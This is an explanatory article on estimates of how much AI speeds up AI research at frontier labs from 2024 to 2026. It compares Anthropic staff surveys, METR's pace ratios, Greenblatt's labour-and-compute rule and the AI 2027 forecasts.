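# How much is AI speeding up AI research at frontier labs? Published estimates, 2024 to 2026

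## What does an estimate of AI research speedup measure?

Companies that build large AI models use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, read research papers and generate training data, and at the leading companies people now write very little code by hand. Since late 2024 forecasters, outside evaluators and company staff have published estimates of how much faster AI research goes as a result, and the estimates run from about 1.1 times to 12 times. The number bears on safety. If AI helps a company finish its next model sooner, and that model then does more of the work on its successor, people have less time to check each one before it is in use, as Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the name for AI that develops its own successors.)

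Four organisations come up often in this debate. Anthropic is the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what the most advanced models can do. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, proposed definitions of speedup that some METR staff now also use. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in stages.

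The figures for Anthropic alone, all from 2026, differ widely. In April the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model, that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In the same report, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

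METR gave the 12 little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the poll answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company. Low effort could make the answers inaccurate, but the difference between a person and a company would remain even if every answer were exactly right. Most of what follows concerns that difference.

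### From faster coding to faster researchers

The narrowest quantity is coding uplift, which is how many times faster people write code with AI than without it. A programmer who now needs twenty minutes for a function that used to take an hour has a coding uplift of 3.

Researcher uplift is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI, in every part of their job, to match their output with AI. Greenblatt calls it serial labour acceleration and defines it with a hypothetical choice in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking, with no loss of quality and no burnout. If the company would be indifferent between the two, researcher uplift is 4.

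Coding is only part of a researcher's work, so a large gain in coding makes for a smaller gain overall. How large a part is uncertain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses one half, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, and he stresses that he is unsure of it. Take that half, and suppose coding becomes 3 times faster while everything else goes at its old speed. Work that used to fill one unit of time now takes 0.5 for the other tasks and 0.5/3 for the coding:

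1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5

If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI makes it 3 times as fast, the researcher gets through the same work 1.5 times as fast. Speeding up coding further has diminishing returns. Making it 20 times as fast makes the whole job 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast, because the other half of the job still takes as long as before. The overall speedup also depends on how much of the job is coding. If coding is 30% of the job, making it 3 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.25 times as fast.

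This calculation assumes a fixed mix of work, but people write more code when it becomes quicker to write. If they choose sensibly, they do at least as well as they would with the old mix, so 1.5 is a lower bound for a researcher in this position. Kwa's economic model of Anthropic's code output allows for such shifts and gives a researcher uplift above 2.

The same shift in the mix of work can also badly inflate an estimate. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people were producing). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three wordings the question used. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who has AI build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken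 a long time to build by hand, but it isn't important to the project, and the researcher would probably have skipped it without AI.

A reported speedup can be much larger than the gain in useful output. Suppose a researcher spends 35 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI does not speed up, and the other 5 hours having AI produce dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Repeating that week without AI would take 135 hours, so the researcher could honestly report a speedup of 3.4 times. But if the dashboards are worth no more than five hours of the researcher's ordinary work, AI has not increased the researcher's useful output.

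Greenblatt uses a separate term, "current work acceleration", for the answer to the question about repeating last week's work. He also sets aside the fraction of work that AI does, such as the share of lines of code it writes, because it is hard to convert into researcher uplift. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected more bluntly that both measures are relatively useless because AI changes what work a company does.

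Researcher uplift also differs from parallel labour acceleration, which measures AI's effect as an increase in the number of staff instead of their speed. AI that is as useful as quadrupling the staff adds much less than AI that makes the existing staff work 4 times as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland) assumes that going from 800 to 4,000 employees multiplies effective labour by 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and that returns fall off much faster beyond that size. On that assumption, a manager who says that AI is "like having five times the team" is describing a researcher uplift closer to 3.

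Even one person's estimates vary with what counts as "research". After the Mythos Preview announcement, Greenblatt's best guess for researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, with low confidence, but for research engineering alone (building and running experiments, as opposed to deciding which to run) it was about 1.75. The estimates of 1.4 and 1.6 he gave earlier in the year, in *My picture of the present in AI*, were also for research engineering only, so comparing them directly with an estimate for the whole company would overstate the speedup.

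### From faster researchers to faster research

The progress multiplier is the rate of AI research progress with AI help, divided by the rate the same lab would have without it. It is usually even lower than researcher uplift, because testing new ideas also takes computing power, or compute. As Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains, a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and training a new generation of model can take months. A researcher who can now write an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, and further reductions would partly ease this limit.

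Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining the two inputs is

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour means researcher uplift and compute means compute for experiments, both relative to a starting value of 1. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With compute fixed, only the labour term moves. A researcher uplift of 4 gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the research progress. To get to 2 times, a lab needs a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

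Two figures that look contradictory can therefore both be true. Kwa notes that his own result, a researcher uplift of 2.8, would mean under Greenblatt's rule that research goes only about 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a twofold speedup.

The exponents in this rule are Greenblatt's own guess, and nobody has fitted them to data from inside a lab. He calls 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", and says the same of the reverse. He expects the formula to hold roughly as long as neither input changes by more than a factor of about 30. The form of the formula may also be wrong. It is a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that a 1% rise in labour always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce compute is relative to labour. If compute is harder to replace than that, adding labour can raise output only up to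 a limit.

The table holds compute fixed throughout. In its last row, labour and compute have the same weights as in Greenblatt's rule but are harder to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compared with 1 in Cobb-Douglas). In that case, no amount of labour could speed up research by more than about 2.2 times.

| How labour and compute combine | Research progress at a researcher uplift of 4 | Researcher uplift needed for 2 times the research progress |
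|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.7 |
| Labour exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 2.1 times | 3.5 |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 |
| Same weights as Greenblatt's, compute harder to replace | 1.7 times | 11 |

The case for giving labour a large exponent rests mostly on a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. They imagine a company with the same total compute as a normal AI lab, but only a week to use it instead of a year, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that the normal lab would match this company's output in a tenth of a year or less. If the company would be that badly hobbled, labour matters a great deal even when compute is plentiful. The guess fits the rule: at an exponent of 0.55, cutting working time by a factor of 50 should cut progress by a factor of 8.6, before accounting for the smaller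 and weaker staff. But the guess and the exponent both come from Greenblatt's judgement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider an obvious objection. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would grow hardly any more. AI labs may likewise have settled on a balance of staff and chips in which losing labour slows research a lot and adding labour speeds it up only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the field has no settled balance, because the compute used in AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012 and 2025, and research kept progressing throughout. They add that a company cannot simply buy much faster or much better researchers, so no lab has adjusted its balance to suit them either.

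This seems a fair argument against a narrow sweet spot, but it doesn't determine the exponent. Steady progress across a huge range of compute is compatible with a labour exponent of either 0.3 or 0.7, and these produce very different results in the table. Greenblatt and Lifland were also arguing about full automation, with researchers running 50 times faster, while the estimates from 2024 to 2026 are about much smaller changes.

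Faster research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because models also improve through larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a researcher uplift of 4 makes research about 2.1 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3. By his account, the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is about 8. Anthropic has implied a figure of about 40. Its staff survey for Mythos Preview gave an uplift of about 4, and the system card put the uplift needed for a doubling at roughly ten times what the company observed. Greenblatt doubts this and thinks an uplift of 40 would speed up overall progress by much more than a factor of 2. By his arithmetic, Anthropic could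 be right only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 or if compute were harder to replace than his rule allows. Either is conceivable, but Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not published the model behind its claim.

Greenblatt's own estimate contains four numbers that someone could quote as "the speedup at Anthropic". He estimates a speedup of 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for everything researchers do. Under his rule, the 1.55 becomes about 1.27 for research progress and about 1.18 for AI progress as a whole.

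Under the same rule, if the staff's figure of 12 were a true researcher uplift, research would go 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about 3 times as fast, which is at the top of the range that METR thought possible for Anthropic's pace (1.3 to 3 times). Scarce compute therefore explains much of the gap between 12 and 1.9, and the most likely reason for the rest is that 12 overstates researcher uplift. But the size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the labour exponent, which is disputed. With an exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 12 would make research 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would leave hardly any conflict to explain.

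### Pace and baselines

The progress multiplier is always an inference, because nobody can observe the same lab working without AI. Outsiders can instead observe the pace ratio, which is the rate at which a lab's models improve now divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. METR's 1.9 is a pace ratio based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

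A pace ratio includes acceleration from any cause. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the original index, found that the best score by any company's model began to climb about 90% faster in April 2024, which is also a pace ratio of 1.9. Epoch connects this acceleration with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. People could have come up with these new research ideas without AI's help. METR roughly estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration behind Anthropic's ratio of 1.9. The same ratio can therefore reflect a small AI contribution or a large one, and distinguishing the two requires a separate estimate of the share caused by AI.

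A pace ratio can also understate AI's contribution. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a lab may need more effort each year just to keep its pace. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If a lab's pace stays flat despite that growth, AI may still be contributing a lot, but harder problems are cancelling out the gain. Greenblatt deliberately leaves this rising difficulty out of the rule, which describes only the speed of research at a given moment.

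An estimate of "the rate at which models improve" also depends on how improvement is measured. A benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and according to Infobae, METR warned that its index might therefore exaggerate the real improvement. For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025) instead defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The two measures may give different ratios for the same lab over the same months.

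Estimates also differ in their baseline, the period or imagined situation they compare against. Greenblatt's definition of researcher uplift compares a company with itself using no AI, or only the AI of 2020. The baseline for METR's pace ratio is Anthropic between March 2024 and October 2025, when its staff already had AI help. Any comparison with 2024 leaves out whatever AI was already contributing that year.

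The speedup over a lab with no AI is the speedup AI has added since the baseline period multiplied by the speedup it already provided during that period. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, depending on how one combines it with the other causes. If that factor is 1.7 and AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast during the baseline period, the speedup over a lab with no AI is 1.7 × 1.1, or about 1.9. This matches the original ratio only by coincidence. An unusual baseline causes a larger error than omitting a factor of 1.1. METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally slow, in which case part of the 1.9 is a return to normal speed.

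Percentages are a more minor source of confusion, because the same percentage means a different speedup when it describes time saved rather than speed gained. A 10% speedup means 1.1 times the old speed, a 90% acceleration means 1.9 times, and a "100% boost" means 2 times. But a task that takes 50% less time goes at twice the old speed, and one that takes 90% less time goes at ten times.

The choice of quantity matters for Anthropic's own danger threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company has committed to stronger security and closer internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The Mythos Preview system card specifies that the doubling must be both "sustained" and "AI-attributable", so the threshold is a progress multiplier of 2. A pace ratio of 1.9 could correspond to a multiplier above or below 2, depending on how much of the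 acceleration AI caused and how much AI was already helping in the baseline years.

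## What did forecasters and researchers estimate in 2024 and 2025?

In late 2024 and 2025, most published guesses at the progress multiplier were between 1.05 and 1.3. The forecasters had very little evidence, and the survey they cited most often had four respondents.

### The survey of four researchers

Before publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project sent a questionnaire to researchers at leading AI companies. One optional question was "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" Algorithmic progress means better methods for building and training models, as opposed to more chips. The multiplier compares progress at the respondent's company, not the respondent's own productivity, with a world without any AI from after 2022. Four people answered in late 2024, and the reported median was 1.15.

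Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, later listed the individual answers: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. There are five because the list runs to March 2025, though most of the answers date from November. Their median is 1.2, but it rises to 1.25 without the lowest answer, which came from someone who no longer worked at a leading company. That 0.05 difference from one person's answer equals the entire speedup the authors eventually assumed for December 2024.

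Lifland thought the answers were too high. He expected researchers to discount too little when converting faster work into faster overall progress, especially when filling in a form without anyone to discuss it with. Judging by their replies to other questions, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between the two. Lifland's own best guess was about 1.1, and *AI 2027* used 1.05 for December 2024.

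Getting from 1.2 to 1.05 takes a large correction. Even if the respondents had reported researcher uplift with no discount, Greenblatt's rule would only reduce 1.2 to 1.2^0.55, or about 1.1. Reaching 1.05 would take a labour exponent of about 0.27, half of Greenblatt's. Lifland gave two further reasons for the lower figure. The scenario's baseline was a world without AI from after 2023, not 2022, and its authors gave weight to their own views as well as to the survey. He wasn't sure of the exact process, and said the team had not spent much time on these early numbers. The 1.05 is best treated as the authors' judgement, with the survey as a rough check.

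One reader of the scenario argued in spring 2025 that the true figure was closer to 2, partly because time horizons on METR's tests had begun to double every four months instead of every seven. A researcher at a leading company attributed the faster doubling mostly to AI's help with research. Lifland thought the arrival of reasoning models explained most of the change, and the reader agreed that the dates fit that explanation better.

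The reader also cited a researcher who had come from physics and claimed to get 2 to 10 times as much done, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said that engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Lifland expected such anecdotes from people outside the leading AI companies, whose work needs less compute and more often starts from scratch. But when asked whether a rerun of the survey would now give a median of at least 1.33, he said that sounded about right.

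### AI 2027's path and its grading

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, describing themselves as highly uncertain. Its dashboard tracks the progress multiplier of a fictional leading company. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this multiplier as the speedup in algorithmic progress from AI, compared with humans working without it. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.13 in April 2025, 1.21 in August, 1.30 in December and 1.9 by the end of 2026.

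The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with actual events. It gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The pace was roughly 65% for the predictions together and 17% for the speedup of AI research.

That 17% is easy to misread. At least one commentator took it to mean that the speedup had reached only 17% of its predicted size, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both wrote to correct him. It describes movement along the predicted path since April 2025. On the dashboard's figures the multiplier should have risen by 0.17 between April and December, from 1.13 to 1.30. If the pace is the share of that rise that took place, the multiplier rose by about 0.03 and stood at about 1.16. (Lifland's correction put it as progress being "17% slower" than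 predicted, but that would be a pace of 83%, which does not fit the authors' explanation of the low grade.)

They explained that they had changed their minds about the starting point. After *AI 2027* appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally believed for April. According to Kokotajlo, the speedup rose at roughly the rate they had expected but was lower throughout. If it rose by exactly 0.17 to reach 1.16, it started at about 1.0, which would mean that the AI tools of early 2025 had not sped up research at all. Since the rate was only roughly as expected, those tools could have provided a small speedup, but not a large one.

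Nobody had measured the speedup at either date, so the grade compares two of the authors' guesses. Lifland called the current value an educated guess. The grade is decent evidence that the authors had been too optimistic about the tools of early 2025, judging by their own later view, but poor evidence that AI's contribution grew slowly during the year.

### Greenblatt's argument about day-long tasks

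Greenblatt's figures for 2025 were lower still. In the second half of the year, he guessed that AI was making research engineering at AI companies about 1.2 times as fast. He thought this estimate was generous and saw some chance that AI was slowing the engineers down.

He then worked out what faster engineering does for research:

research speed = (engineering speed^0.7)^0.6

The 0.7 reflects his view that engineering is most but not all of the labour in AI research. The 0.6 is the weight of labour relative to compute, slightly higher than the 0.55 in his usual rule. To get from research to AI progress as a whole, he assumed that research accounts for at most 65% of progress. He chose all three numbers to favour a large speedup.

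| Speed of research engineering | Speed of AI research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (his generous guess for 2025) | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The middle column is the one to compare with *AI 2027*, because both describe the speed of research at a leading company. Greenblatt's 1.08 is well below the 1.21 that the scenario gave for August 2025.

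Greenblatt was arguing against people who expected AI progress to take off once AI could do a full day's engineering. He considered AI that succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that take an AI company's engineers eight hours. He equated this with a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, because real work is messier than a test. On the trend he expected, AI would reach that level in about 1.3 years. People would still have to do whatever the AI could not, which would limit the gain. He estimated that engineering would speed up about 2 times once engineers had adapted, and thought a fourfold speedup would be hard to reach. With less generous assumptions than those in the table, he estimated that overall progress would speed up about 1.15 times.

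As a check, he drew a curve from the present to the arrival of a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Greenblatt supposed that it was five years away at the current rate of progress and that it would make research 5 times as fast, which is 3.6 times for overall progress. He let the gain above 1 grow exponentially, from 0.05 to 2.6:

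overall speedup = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6/0.05)^(t/5)

Here t is time in years, if progress continues at its current rate. The speedup is 1.14 after 1.3 years and 1.24 after two years. Faster progress also brings better AI sooner, but including that feedback raises the two figures only to 1.15 and 1.30. With the feedback included, overall progress takes about three years to double in speed.

The two methods agree closely, but they share an assumption. Greenblatt took the fivefold speedup at the end of the curve from *AI 2027*, and he acknowledged that the reasoning behind it was much like his own. The curve's near-term values also depend heavily on its starting point. With a present speedup of 1.2 instead of 1.05, the same formula gives 1.39 after 1.3 years instead of 1.14, though Greenblatt noted that the superhuman coder would arrive only half a year sooner. The check therefore gives little reassurance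 to anyone who doubts the 1.05, which came from a guess about engineers.

Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that AI able to do eight-hour tasks would more than double the speed of overall progress. About half of that probability came from the possibility that AI would help in ways unlike an employee's work, such as producing enormous numbers of training environments for its successors.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that a substantial speedup might begin when AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which it estimates was about four years away. It also reports that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. However, the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by growth closer to the old rate.

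Greenblatt made his most concrete forecasts that autumn in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He expected AI to make research engineering about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026 and about 2 times as fast by early 2027. He estimated that doubling engineering speed would make overall progress at most about 1.2 times as fast. Even if engineers worked 10 times as fast, he wrote, AI progress might be only about 1.7 times as fast.

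Anthropic was predicting AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by early 2027, and Greenblatt sketched how much faster its engineers would have to work for that to happen. His sketch started with a speedup of 1.3 times in October 2025, which he thought was already above the true value, and rose to 1.8 in March 2026, almost 3 in June and 5 in September. He said he would expect powerful AI much sooner if engineers really were working 3 times as fast by June 2026 and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks. He also warned that the size of the speedup might be hard to establish.

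### The model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the expected date of fully automated coding about three to five years later. This was in large part because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. Many researchers claimed in December 2025 that AI was accelerating their work, but the project considered the true extent unclear, though probably above zero.

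The project's median estimate was that AI tools gave a leading company the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers. (Its website at first showed an outdated value of 1.6.) The model takes the square root to convert extra engineers into coding speed, so having 1.8 times as many engineers is equivalent to the same engineers coding about 1.34 times as fast.

Most of the gap between this 1.8 and the survey's 1.15 disappears when engineering speedup is converted to research speedup, so the two figures do not show that AI's contribution rose sharply within a year. Greenblatt's formula converts an engineering speedup of 1.34 into a research speedup of about 1.13, and the right figure is probably a little lower because coding is only part of engineering. *AI 2027* gave 1.13 for April 2025, so this result fits its authors' assessment of their own forecast. It is not independent support,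 because the same small group produced both numbers.

### Why experts read the same tools differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the discussion. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped write the report, so it is not a fully independent source.

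The participants agreed that the leading companies were using their own models heavily, and that staff often had new models before the public did. They did not arrive at an estimate of the speedup, but they offered anecdotes. A successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described using AI to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

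Neither story is much evidence about the multiplier. In the first, the multiplier depends on how much of the researcher's work consists of well-chosen tasks, and in the second, on how valuable the extra environments are. The second story is also an early example of the unusual kind of help for which Greenblatt had reserved part of his 15%.

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas about how automation would proceed. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the work, increasing the boost from perhaps 20% at first to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Others agreed that the share would grow but thought each round of improvement might yield too little to sustain the next. Still others expected the tasks AI cannot do to limit overall progress, or expected researchers to keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of human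 work. A 20% boost in 2025 is consistent with all of these views.

The same observation could therefore support opposite conclusions. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign that they lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would improve quickly once the tools did. The growing share of automated tasks was just as ambiguous. It might mean that the remaining tasks would soon be automated, or that AI was running out of tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check.

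Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute. This seems right about the future course of automation, but less so about the speedup at a given moment. People with any of these views of the future could accept that AI now makes a lab's research 1.1 times as fast, or 1.5 times. Some of the evidence that the workshop wanted bears directly on the speedup, such as companies' own measurements of how much less compute they need each year to train a model to a fixed standard. In 2025, outsiders saw such figures only when a company chose to release them.

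## How much faster do Anthropic's staff say AI makes them?

Anthropic has asked its own staff several times how much more they get done with AI. The average answer was 1.5 times as much in August 2025 and about 12 times as much in October 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the company changed whom it asked, what it asked and how it averaged the answers from one survey to the next.

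| When | Model | Who answered | Speedup reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers from across the company | Mean 1.5 |
| September 2025 | Early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | Median 1.25, mean 1.38 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 technical staff, mostly very heavy users | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
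| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Technical staff | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff who answered informal polls | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Staff who answered informal polls | About 12 |

Anthropic published its results for 2025 and for Opus 4.6 as percentage gains. The table converts them to multiples, so a gain of 100% appears as 2 times. The date given for each system card is its month of publication.

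### The survey of August 2025

The earliest survey is also the largest and best documented. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Sixty-eight responded to posts on Slack, the company's internal chat. The other 64 came from 20 teams that Anthropic chose to cover the whole organisation. It messaged 207 members of those teams directly, and fewer than a third replied.

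In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff answered the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" by picking one of eight options, which ranged from getting less done than before to getting over 100% more done in the same time. They reported an average gain of 50%, and recalled a gain of 20% for 12 months earlier. So by their own account, AI made them about 1.25 times as productive as it had a year before (1.5/1.2).

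The form had no way to record very large gains. Fourteen per cent of respondents chose the top answer, which covered any increase to more than double, so the average depends on the number used for that answer. Suppose Anthropic counted each of these respondents as having a gain of 110%, but they actually got four times as much done, a gain of 300%. The true average would then have been about 77%, not 50%.

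The 50% figure may also have been too high. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it, and they used Claude in 59% of their work, so roughly 16% of all their work was extra. The question was about getting "more done", and respondents had to decide for themselves whether to count work nobody needed, such as an unnecessary dashboard. If the 16% is a share of output and all of it was worthless, the gain in useful output was only about 26%. That is too pessimistic, because the extra work also included tests and documentation. Even if staff reported accurately, their answers are compatible with a true figure between 1.3 and 1.8 times.

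Staff attributed the gain mainly to higher output. For almost every kind of task, they said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. Some said they spent much longer than before, usually because they had to debug or understand Claude's code. More than half of respondents said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

### Seven researchers and three averages

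A month later, for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven researchers each spent more than two hours trying early versions of the model on their own research tasks. They took notes and kept transcripts. Six then estimated their productivity gains at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, while the seventh gave only comments.

As multiples, the six answers are 1.15, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2. Their median is 1.25, halfway between the two middle answers. Their ordinary mean is 1.38. The geometric mean, the sixth root of their product, lies between the two:

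(1.15 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.4 × 2)^(1/6) = 1.35

The geometric mean suits multiples because it treats going from 1 to 2 and going from 2 to 4 as equal steps. It is also less sensitive to one very high answer than the ordinary mean, though more so than the median. The table below shows how each average changes if the researcher who gave the highest answer drops out, or answers 8x instead of 2x. The highest answer in the survey for Opus 4.6 the following February was 8x.

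| Most enthusiastic answer | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 times (as reported) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 8 times | 1.25 | 1.70 | 2.38 |

With six answers, raising one by 6 raises the mean by 1. In the August survey of 132 people, the same change would have raised the mean by less than 0.05. The median doesn't depend on how far above the middle an answer is, but adding or removing an answer can still shift it a little. If the seventh researcher had given a number, the median would have been between 1.2 and 1.3.

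All three averages are below August's 1.5, although Sonnet 4.5 was a newer model. The two groups were too different for this to show that the newer model helped less. There were far more respondents in August, and they had different jobs and filled in a form about their usual work, whereas the seven had just spent two hours looking for the model's strengths and weaknesses. The difference gives an idea of how much the method alone can change the result.

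### Heavy users

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported on 18 technical staff who had done the same two-hour exercise. Most were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool, in which the model edits files and runs commands itself, many steps at a time. Nine reported gains of at least 100%. The median reported gain was 100% and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the baseline.

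The mean gain of 220%, or 3.2 times, is far above the median of 2 times, which implies some very large answers. Nine people reported gains below 100%, so the other nine must have averaged at least 340%, or 4.4 times, more than double the median.

The choice of average mattered because the survey was part of a safety test of whether the model was close to automating the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would rule this out only if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace such a researcher and the median speedup was below 3 times. None of the 18 participants thought it could, and the median speedup of 2 times was below the limit, but the mean of 3.2 would have exceeded it.

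Much of the rise in the median from 1.25 to 2 in two months could come from the choice of participants rather than progress in AI. In the August survey, people who used Claude more also reported larger gains, and 14% (about 18 people) chose the top answer. If Anthropic had surveyed only those 18 in August, it would have found a median above 2, even with older models.

Sixteen people gave estimates for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, according to LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter that quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). As multiples, the median was still 2, while the mean had fallen from 3.2 to 2.5. Opus 4.6 was a stronger model, so the fall probably reflects who happened to be in each group. If only one person answered 700%, that answer alone raised the mean from about 2.2 to 2.5.

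In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised how Anthropic presented a staff survey in the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The mistake seems to concern a yes-or-no question, so it probably does not affect the productivity figures, but in groups of 16 or 18 people one miscounted answer is about 6% of the total. METR asked for a larger sample, finer answer options and differently framed questions. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its criticism does not extend to the survey on Mythos Preview.

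### Mythos Preview

Anthropic asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI help at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that it matched the company's experience of the model, but it estimated that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2.

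The Mythos Preview figure was also the first to be published as a geometric mean, but that change cannot explain the rise from Opus 4.6. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5. The geometric mean of the reported speedups therefore grew by a factor of at least 1.6 between the two models. Either staff found Mythos Preview much more useful, or Anthropic asked different people or a different question.

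The system card did not settle which. Greenblatt complained on Redwood Research's blog that there was almost no public information about the survey, including the question and how long people had spent on it. He thought well-informed employees who had considered the matter in some detail would put researcher uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, many who answered 4 may have been estimating something else, such as how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Anthropic later published more about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Those results also concern Mythos, not Opus 4.7, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

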